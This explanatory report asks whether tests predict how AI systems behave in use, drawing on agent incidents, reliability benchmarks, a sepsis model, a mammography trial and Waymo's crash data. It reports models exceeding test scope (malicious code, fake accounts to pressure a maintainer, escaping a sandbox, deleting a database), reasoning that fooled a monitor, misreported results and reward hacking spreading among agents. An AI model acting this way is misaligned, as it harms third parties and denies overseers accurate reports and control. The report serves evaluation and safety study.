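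Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them finish the task, and that they had been reckless about harm. It found no sign that they had pursued goals of their own or hidden what they did, and it thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

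AISI had a separate incident in July while testing Mythos 5, this time with internet access that the testers had provided on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found that this caused no real-world harm. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

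In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing around it is real.

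Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test, whereas these models behaved worse than usual when they mistakenly believed they were in one. Anthropic suggests this may be because it trains its models largely in simulations, so they may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. A tester who tells a model that nothing is real may therefore be measuring how it behaves when it thinks harm doesn't count. The result does show how the model behaves when it mistakes real work for an exercise, but it may not show how the model behaves when it takes its surroundings seriously.

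How often failures appear also depends heavily on the test conditions. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while the institute saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The two figures come from different exercises and count different kinds of misconduct, so neither should be read as a model's failure rate. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. Its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

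### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model share its faults, so they can all fail together, like the insured retailers in the earlier example. Such failures can overwhelm the people who would normally step in when a system goes wrong.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each hospital's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving dangerous doses on any given day. The failures could be independent, or the hospitals could all use the same model, so that a single fault makes every copy fail on the same day.

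| | Independent failures | Simultaneous failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals failing per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which no hospital fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days on which more than ten hospitals fail | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hospitals failing on the worst of those days | Probably 11 | 1,000 |

Spare pharmacists who can cover ten hospitals at a time will cope with independent failures for longer than anyone needs to plan for. But if failures are simultaneous, all 1,000 hospitals fail at once about every 2.7 years, with nobody to cover for them.

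Simultaneous failures can also make a system look more reliable than it is. In a year, the independent systems would produce about 365 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 10 per cent. The identical systems have a 69 per cent chance of producing none. An analyst might then count 365,000 days of hospital use without a failure, apply the failure-free formula and conclude that the failure rate was below about one in 120,000. The true rate would still be one in 1,000, because the identical systems provide only 365 independent observations, not the 365,000 that the analyst counted.

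Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If the hospitals share only a tenth of the risk, all 1,000 will still fail together about once every 27 years. Identical copies also need a common trigger to fail at once, such as a faulty update, a new drug that the model misreads, or an attacker who finds wording that works on every copy.

The 2026 incidents offer some evidence of shared faults. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in all four runs and continued each time after recognising that the company was real. Four runs are too few to estimate how often copies of a model fail together. The three models in the first incidents behaved differently, so a hospital network could gain some protection by using several models. But if models from different companies reason badly in similar ways, as Järviniemi and colleagues found, a second supplier will add less protection than it appears to.

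### Limiting what a system can reach

People who oppose a pause often reply that a model cannot damage what it cannot reach. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the break-ins mainly as containment failures that long-established security practices can prevent. UK AISI takes a similar view of its own incident, concluding in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

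Barriers such as the refund agent's payment limit are a good answer to the problem of test recognition, because they work even if the agent behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

Barriers are only a partial answer to rare and new failures. A barrier can stop an unforeseen failure if the failure has to pass through it, but OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The more capable a model is, the less we can infer from a barrier's past success against weaker ones. Many useful jobs also require access to something valuable, such as payment software for an agent that pays refunds.

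Barriers help with simultaneous failures only if they limit the total damage, as the retailer's daily limit on refunds did. Barriers can also share faults. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests that came from the same supplier and involved the same mistaken assumption about the internet.

### Evidence from inside the model

Another reply is that researchers can measure the numerical activity inside a model's neural network and try to work out what that activity represents, instead of relying on what the model does in tests or writes about itself. Such measurements might reveal that a model recognised a test but didn't mention it, or that its internal activity pointed to a different belief from the one it stated.

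In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written reasoning made a harmful action look harmless to one of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, which described everything as simulated, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions.

So far, the internal evidence is much less decisive. Anthropic found that this evidence "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state supported. Most of the case for biased reasoning came from changing the evidence given to the model and observing its behaviour. The measurement that linked test recognition to choices in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audits did not show what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test.

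Better measurements would help most with the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, because testers could discount the runs in which this recognition affected the result. They would help less with rare failures, since researchers can measure activity only in situations they have thought to create. Shared faults are easier to correct when copies are identical, because a fault found in one copy is present in all of them and a single update can fix it everywhere.

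### The cost of waiting

Withholding a useful system also does harm. If doctors miss twice as many tumours as the scanning system described earlier, hospitals that wait for better evidence before using it will harm patients. This is a strong argument against applying the same standard to every AI system. A hospital can check a scanning system against later diagnoses and keep doctors ready to take over, and the system is unlikely to behave better during tests than in normal use.

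The harm from waiting is a reason to accept weaker evidence when the benefits are large, but it does not refute any of the three arguments about the evidence. How much weaker the evidence can be depends on the worst possible loss. Suppose a very capable system would save 10,000 lives a year, but has some chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. On average, it saves more lives than it takes only if that chance is below one in 1,000, and showing this from a disaster-free record alone would take about 3,000 years.

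A ban on more capable models would not require withdrawing existing ones, so patients could keep the benefits they already have. They would lose any discoveries that the next models might have produced. That loss could be large, but nobody can measure it in advance.

Developers also tend to see a system's benefits before its dangers. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way, and one without. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on behavioural tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

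## Do test results predict performance in use?

A test result can mislead a buyer even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. The test cases may be easier than the job, or the test may leave out the people and software that the system will work with. Businesses and hospitals still have to choose AI systems largely on test results, because a new system has no record of use. The best evidence on how well those results predict performance in use comes from AI agents, which researchers have begun to test more thoroughly, and from medicine, where they have studied systems in hospitals.

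### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 90 and never solves the other ten. Agent B has a 90 per cent chance of solving any task on any attempt, whatever happened last time. Both score 90 per cent on average, but they differ as soon as someone repeats the tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
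| Tasks solved five times out of five | 90% | 59% (0.9⁵) |
| Tasks solved in at least three of five attempts | 90% | 99% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 90% | 99.999% |

A retailer that wants customers with the same complaint to get the same answer will prefer A. Staff can take over the requests that A always gets wrong, like the gift-card orders in the earlier example.

B's mistakes are harder to predict than A's, but repetition can remove most of them. If the retailer runs B five times on each request and follows the majority, the error rate falls from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Repetition does not help with A, which makes the same mistake every time. The retailer has to take the vote before any money moves, and the error rate falls this far only if B's errors are independent.

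Real agents fall between these extremes. The cheaper model in the airline test described earlier succeeded in about 30 per cent of single attempts and completed 8 per cent of the tasks in all five attempts. An agent like A would have completed 30 per cent of the tasks all five times, and an agent like B only 0.2 per cent. Most tests of agents run each task once and report the average, so a buyer cannot tell whether an agent is more like A or B, or which remedy would help.

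### Measuring what the average hides

Researchers at Princeton University have tried to fill this gap. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turns the four dimensions of reliability introduced earlier into twelve measurements:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
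| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested the models on two existing sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. It originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors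 in 24, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, renamed and reformatted the data, and gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

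To score the consistency of outcomes on one task, they take the share of runs that succeeded, p, and calculate

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A would therefore score 1, while B would average about 0.71 over five runs. The formula in the February version mistakenly gave 0 to any task with mixed results, which would have reduced B's score to 0.59. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's post about that version, *New Paper*, therefore gave too low a range for this measure, 0.30 to 0.75. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses the corrected formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87.

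The correction did not change the main finding that accuracy rose steadily across models released over 24 months, while overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

Progress also differed between measurements. Newer models estimate their overall success rate much better than older ones did, and they break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Most models handle failed tools well, but rewording an instruction still causes some to fail, which matters to a retailer because customers word the same complaint differently. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action across runs but take them in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps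 because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

Better calibration does not necessarily help an agent distinguish its successes from its failures. An agent that solves 80 per cent of its tasks can be well calibrated by stating 80 per cent confidence every time. The most accurate agent on the tracker did solve 80 per cent of its tasks, but given one success and one failure, it rated the success higher only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A retailer that asked such an agent to pass its doubtful cases to staff would get little help.

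### How much the Princeton results show

Consistency is useful only in an agent that is also accurate. The least accurate agent on the tracker solved 17 per cent of its tasks, yet its outcomes were more consistent than those of ten of the other 14 agents, because it repeatedly failed the same tasks.

The claim that reliability has improved only a little depends partly on how the researchers combine their measurements. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because an average could hide rare disasters. Most agents already scored close to the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, so that part of the average had little room to rise. Overall scores on the tracker range from 0.69 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.87 for the highest. The gap to a perfect score therefore shrinks from 0.31 to 0.13, which some people would call a large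 improvement. The evidence of slow progress is stronger for particular measurements, such as whether an agent gets the same task right twice.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that they could be wrong. If the trend in their February data continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They think this is unlikely because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be as hard as going from 90 to 99. They also consider that consistency may stop mattering once agents are accurate enough, which for unattended, high-stakes work they put at between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent. At those levels, a refund agent handling 10,000 requests a month would make between ten errors a month and one every ten months.

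The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and several more capable ones have come out since. The researchers also ran each set of tasks with only one agent design, and the same models might have been more reliable with a different one.

Even careful tests can have faults that distort the scores. When the researchers audited their GAIA set-up, they found that agents could read the correct answers in a file they had access to. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to a website that held a copy of the answers. These leaks could make agents look better than they were. But the set-up also lacked software for opening spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included one. On τ-bench, leaving out the 24 faulty tasks made agents look more accurate and better calibrated, because the answer key had marked some of their correct answers wrong. A buyer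 could not have discovered these faults from the published scores alone.

### Would better tests have caught real failures?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* begins with three failures in public use. A coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, bought groceries without asking its user to confirm. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. According to the paper, its measurements could have revealed each weakness before release.

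The researchers did not test any of the three systems. They started from already known failures and picked the measurements that matched. With twelve measurements to choose from, at least one will match almost any failure. The claim is most convincing for Operator, which OpenAI intended to ask before buying anything. A tester who knew that rule could have given it shopping tasks and counted how often it bought something without asking.

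The case that testing would have caught the failure is weaker for Replit. A test would have revealed the danger only if it had included a database the agent could delete and had been run enough times. If the agent deleted the database once in 1,000 runs on average, 130 runs, the number in each model's basic test on τ-bench, would have had only a 12 per cent chance of including a deletion.

For the New York chatbot, the paper suggests checking whether different users got different answers to the same question. But a chatbot that gave every business the same illegal advice would score perfectly on consistency. Comparing the answers with the law would have been the surest way to find the problem, and that is an ordinary test of accuracy on the right questions.

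A fairer test of the measurements would score many agents before release, track them in use, and see whether those with low scores failed more often. Until someone does this, the twelve measurements are a sensible list of things to check, but no one has shown that they predict accidents.

### Trying models on a real job

Another way to narrow the gap is to make the test resemble the job. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the progress of AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models' work had to meet the same standards as an employee's.

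*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. But a manager would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision, and the requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so the result does not show that they could do 65 per cent of the work.

Some of the mistakes would have been hard to spot. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which someone who read only its write-up might have believed.

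In November, Epoch published another round, in which none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly equal scores on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

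The result also depends on who the models are compared with. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre but fell short of an employee. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so a company that let a model grade its own trial could greatly overestimate how well it performed.

Epoch is a single small employer with unusual work, so its figures are weak evidence of how a model would do in a shop or a law firm. The choice of tasks also makes the models look worse. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks that models can do, the models will always fail most of what remains.

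### Agents that see each other's work

Princeton and Epoch tested single agents, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on whether agents in teams learn to reward hack, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work.

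Vaid gave agents programming problems that each came with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code that merely fitted the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent would therefore report the fault or submit correct code and fail, while a cheating agent would write code that returned whatever the test expected.

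Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone, and 94 per cent of the time when it had access to a shared record showing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

The teammate accounted for only part of the increase. The instructions for teams also included a sentence saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1.

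Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, and that they may also simply copy a method that passes. The second explanation fits this result better, because agents can learn how to pass the faulty test from a rejected cheat, even though its rejection gives them no permission to use it.

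Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Early warnings from honest agents worked best. In one experiment without labels on the record, a warning reduced cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning.

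These rates would not apply to an ordinary team of agents, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass. The cheating also did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models differed greatly too, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

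The experiments do show that an agent's failure rate working alone can be a poor guide to its failure rate in a team. If a retailer's refund agents can read one another's past decisions, one wrongly approved refund might become a precedent for hundreds more. The retailer should therefore test the agents with a log of past decisions that includes some wrongly approved refunds. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that such a test would help the retailer choose between models.

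### A sepsis model in a real hospital

Hospitals learned some of these lessons earlier, with much simpler AI. Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

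Epic measured its sepsis prediction model by how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing at random would score 50 per cent, and Epic reported between 76 and 83 per cent. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found 63 per cent.

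At an alert level within the range that Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Doctors had already noticed many of the cases it caught. It could have helped most with patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, but it flagged only 183 of them.

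Part of the gap came from how late the researchers kept counting the model's scores. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the figure rose from 63 to 80 per cent, close to what Epic had reported. By then, doctors may have ordered tests or started treatment, and the scores could reflect those decisions. A warning is useful only if it comes before doctors have recognised the illness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues later confirmed the problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they used only predictions from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection, the model did about as well as chance.

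A test on old records can easily hide this flaw, because the record of a patient with sepsis describes both the illness and the doctors' response to it. The model's score may describe the record accurately but be of no use to a doctor who hasn't yet made up their mind.

Conditions also changed after hospitals installed the model. In the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43 per cent, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. Covid-19 causes many of the same symptoms as sepsis, and no test from before 2020 could have included it.

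Epic has since revised the model and advises hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, so the Michigan results are for an old version. They are still a good example of why a hospital should check a system on its own patients before relying on it.

### A trial in ordinary use

The Michigan researchers checked the model's predictions against what happened to patients, but they did not measure whether patients did better because a hospital had the model. To find that out, researchers need to compare similar patients treated with and without it, as a randomised trial does.

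The largest such trial of AI in cancer screening is MASAI, which recruited about 106,000 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned half the women to this arrangement. For the other half, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for its risk of cancer. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

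Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it. False alarms affected 1.5 per cent of women screened with AI and 1.4 per cent of those screened without it, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily benefit patients, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to harm them.

The main question was how many cancers screening had missed. Doctors call a cancer that comes to light between a clear mammogram and the next screening an interval cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results after following the women for two years:

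| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but allowing for chance, the true difference could be anything from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers, but it doesn't prove that they miss fewer or that fewer women will die.

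A test on old mammograms could not have shown this, because it measures only how the software scores images. A radiologist sees the score and decides whether to call a woman back, and may trust the score too much or ignore it. In MASAI, the women's results depended on both the software and radiologists working under normal time pressure, so the trial measured the combination that a hospital would use.

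Test sets also tend to contain a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. Suppose a system flags 90 per cent of cancers and 5 per cent of healthy images. In a test set with 500 of each, it raises 450 correct flags and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of its flags are right. In ordinary screening, perhaps six women in 1,000 have cancer. Among 100,000 women, the same system raises 540 correct flags and 4,970 false ones, so only about 10 per cent are right. A statistician can calculate that drop in advance, but not how radiologists will respond to flags after seeing that most are false.

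Random assignment also separates the effect of AI from other changes, which a simple record of use cannot do. A hospital that finds more cancers the year after it introduces AI may also have bought better scanners or seen older patients. In MASAI, chance decided which women had AI-supported screening, so the two groups were otherwise alike and the researchers could attribute any difference beyond chance to that screening.

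MASAI tested one AI product with experienced radiologists in one country, so its result is weaker evidence for a hospital with a different product or less experienced staff. The trial also took almost five years from the first mammogram to the final results, and few developers of AI agents keep a model on sale for that long.

A retailer could run a similar trial much faster, because it learns about most wrong refunds within weeks. It could assign each request at random to the agent or to staff, and have someone check the decisions without knowing who made them. If staff get 5 per cent of requests wrong and the agent gets 4 per cent wrong, the retailer would need about 13,500 requests, or around six weeks' work at 10,000 a month, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would be too few to show whether the agent makes mistaken refunds of $5,000 more often than staff do.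 At the earlier rate of one in 2,000 requests, the agent would make only three or four of them in its half of the requests.

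## What the robotaxi record shows and leaves unsettled

Counting harms as rare as the retailer's $5,000 refunds takes a great deal of use. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has had that much. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the mileage, a list of crashes and a comparison with human drivers, so its record is the fullest public test of whether an AI system can earn trust by rarely failing.

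### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The most important figure is the rate of crashes in which someone suffered a serious injury or died. Waymo reports 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The rounding makes these rates too coarse to calculate with, but Waymo also gives the reduction as 94.82 per cent, or 55 fewer crashes. If human drivers would have had B crashes over the same distance,

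0.9482 × B = 55, so B ≈ 58

Waymo's cars therefore had three, and the figures for each city imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. The same calculation gives the counts for milder crashes:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
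| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Three is a small number, so it is reasonable to ask whether Waymo was lucky. Statisticians usually treat crashes as a Poisson process, in which every mile carries the same small risk. If a fleet would have m crashes on average over some distance, its chance of having exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!

The exact 95 per cent interval for a count of three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8. A fleet with a true average below 0.6 would have less than a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more crashes, and one with an average above 8.8 would have less than a 2.5 per cent chance of three or fewer. The human benchmark of 58 is far above that range. If the cars crashed as often as people, the chance of three or fewer crashes would be about two in 10²¹. Even 8.8 crashes would be 85 per cent fewer than 58, so luck could explain the gap only if the human benchmark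 were more than six times too high.

The evidence for single cities is weaker. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of having no serious crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Since luck does not explain the gap, the comparison depends on the human benchmark. Waymo builds it from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then has to account for three differences between the human figures and its own.

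The first is location, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city, where robotaxis do much of their driving. Suppose people drive 20 per cent of their miles downtown, where they have six crashes per million miles, and the rest in suburbs, where they have one. They average two crashes per million miles overall. If they drove 70 per cent of their miles downtown, as a robotaxi might, they would average 4.5. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there.

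The weighting is fair, but it greatly affects the percentages. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65 per cent fewer in Los Angeles. The cars' rates were similar in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, so most of the difference between the percentages came from the human rates, which were 6.71 and 2.49. San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers but only 30 per cent of the miles. Excluding San Francisco, Waymo's cars still had only one serious crash, compared with about 25 expected of human drivers.

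Waymo's crashes are also reported more completely than human drivers' crashes. A federal order requires Waymo to report even slight contact, and in 41 per cent of its reported vehicle collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' injury-crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't adjust the rate for serious crashes, so if some of those also go unreported, the comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are.

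Crashes also have to be counted the same way for Waymo and for human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. Waymo counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the human rate should also be per vehicle, which in this example is one in 100 miles. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of human crashes by the total miles would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

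The comparison still has some weaknesses. Waymo takes the severity of an injury from the police report. When it can't get the report, it marks the case "unknown" and doesn't count it as serious, so the count of three could rise. If ten more crashes turned out to be serious, Waymo's cars would still have had 78 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

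Koopman's warning about flattering baselines applies here too, because the human average includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate a crash rate per mile for sober drivers, because nobody records how far they travel. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30 per cent of American road deaths, so a rough check is to take 30 per cent off the benchmark, which leaves 41 serious crashes to compare with Waymo's three. An average that includes drunk drivers is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, but it is too easy a standard for deciding whether a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person.

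### Who else has checked

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo uses the same methods for its current figures. The reviewers could judge those methods but did not collect the data.

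Insurance claims are a useful cross-check because they reflect who was liable and don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of these claims, so neither study was fully independent. Waymo reports that over 3.8 million miles its cars had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers, and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it reports reductions of 88 per cent for property damage and 92 per cent for injury. Compared with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars with better safety equipment explain very little of the gap.

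Outsiders can check much of Waymo's record because the company publishes its miles for each city and an identifier for each crash, which anyone can look up in the federal database. Tesla disclosed much less when it began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. It had NHTSA withhold the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell what had happened. By October, Tesla had told investors that the Austin cars had driven about 250,000 miles. Human drivers in Austin would have had about 0.04 serious crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record would have shown almost nothing about the risk of serious injury.

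### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo counts deaths among serious crashes and says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be required of a fleet with no deaths, but Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, and a single death raises the requirement well above Waymo's mileage. In one of these crashes, in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty, stationary Waymo, and one person died. Waymo was plainly not to blame, but its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, both for human drivers and for its own cars.

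The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five cities gets much snow. When the software cannot identify something with confidence, the car can request help from human staff in a remote centre, so the crash rate measures the cars and these staff together.

The record also combines miles driven by every version of the software. Waymo points out, correctly, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a useful comparison, but passengers ride only in the current version. One version, released on 20 August 2025, reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo had replaced it everywhere by 17 November. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so this version probably drove around 17 million miles. By the failure-free test, 17 million miles without a serious crash would show only that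 the rate was below about 0.18 per million miles, slightly under the human rate of 0.21.

Waymo has a safety case, whose top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and its engineers test every proposed version against set standards before release. One test compares the car with a model of a sober human driver who is already watching the danger. Waymo uses the crash record only after release, to check whether this process works. The August 2025 version passed this process even though it had a fault that sent cars past stopped school buses.

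### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's required explanation of a fault in its software, attributes the fault to the interaction of two reasonable features. The software had long been designed to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The August version changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the road.

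The fault appeared only with the new version, so more than 100 million miles of earlier driving gave no warning of it. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. Police issued 12 citations before Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. None of these cases led to a collision.

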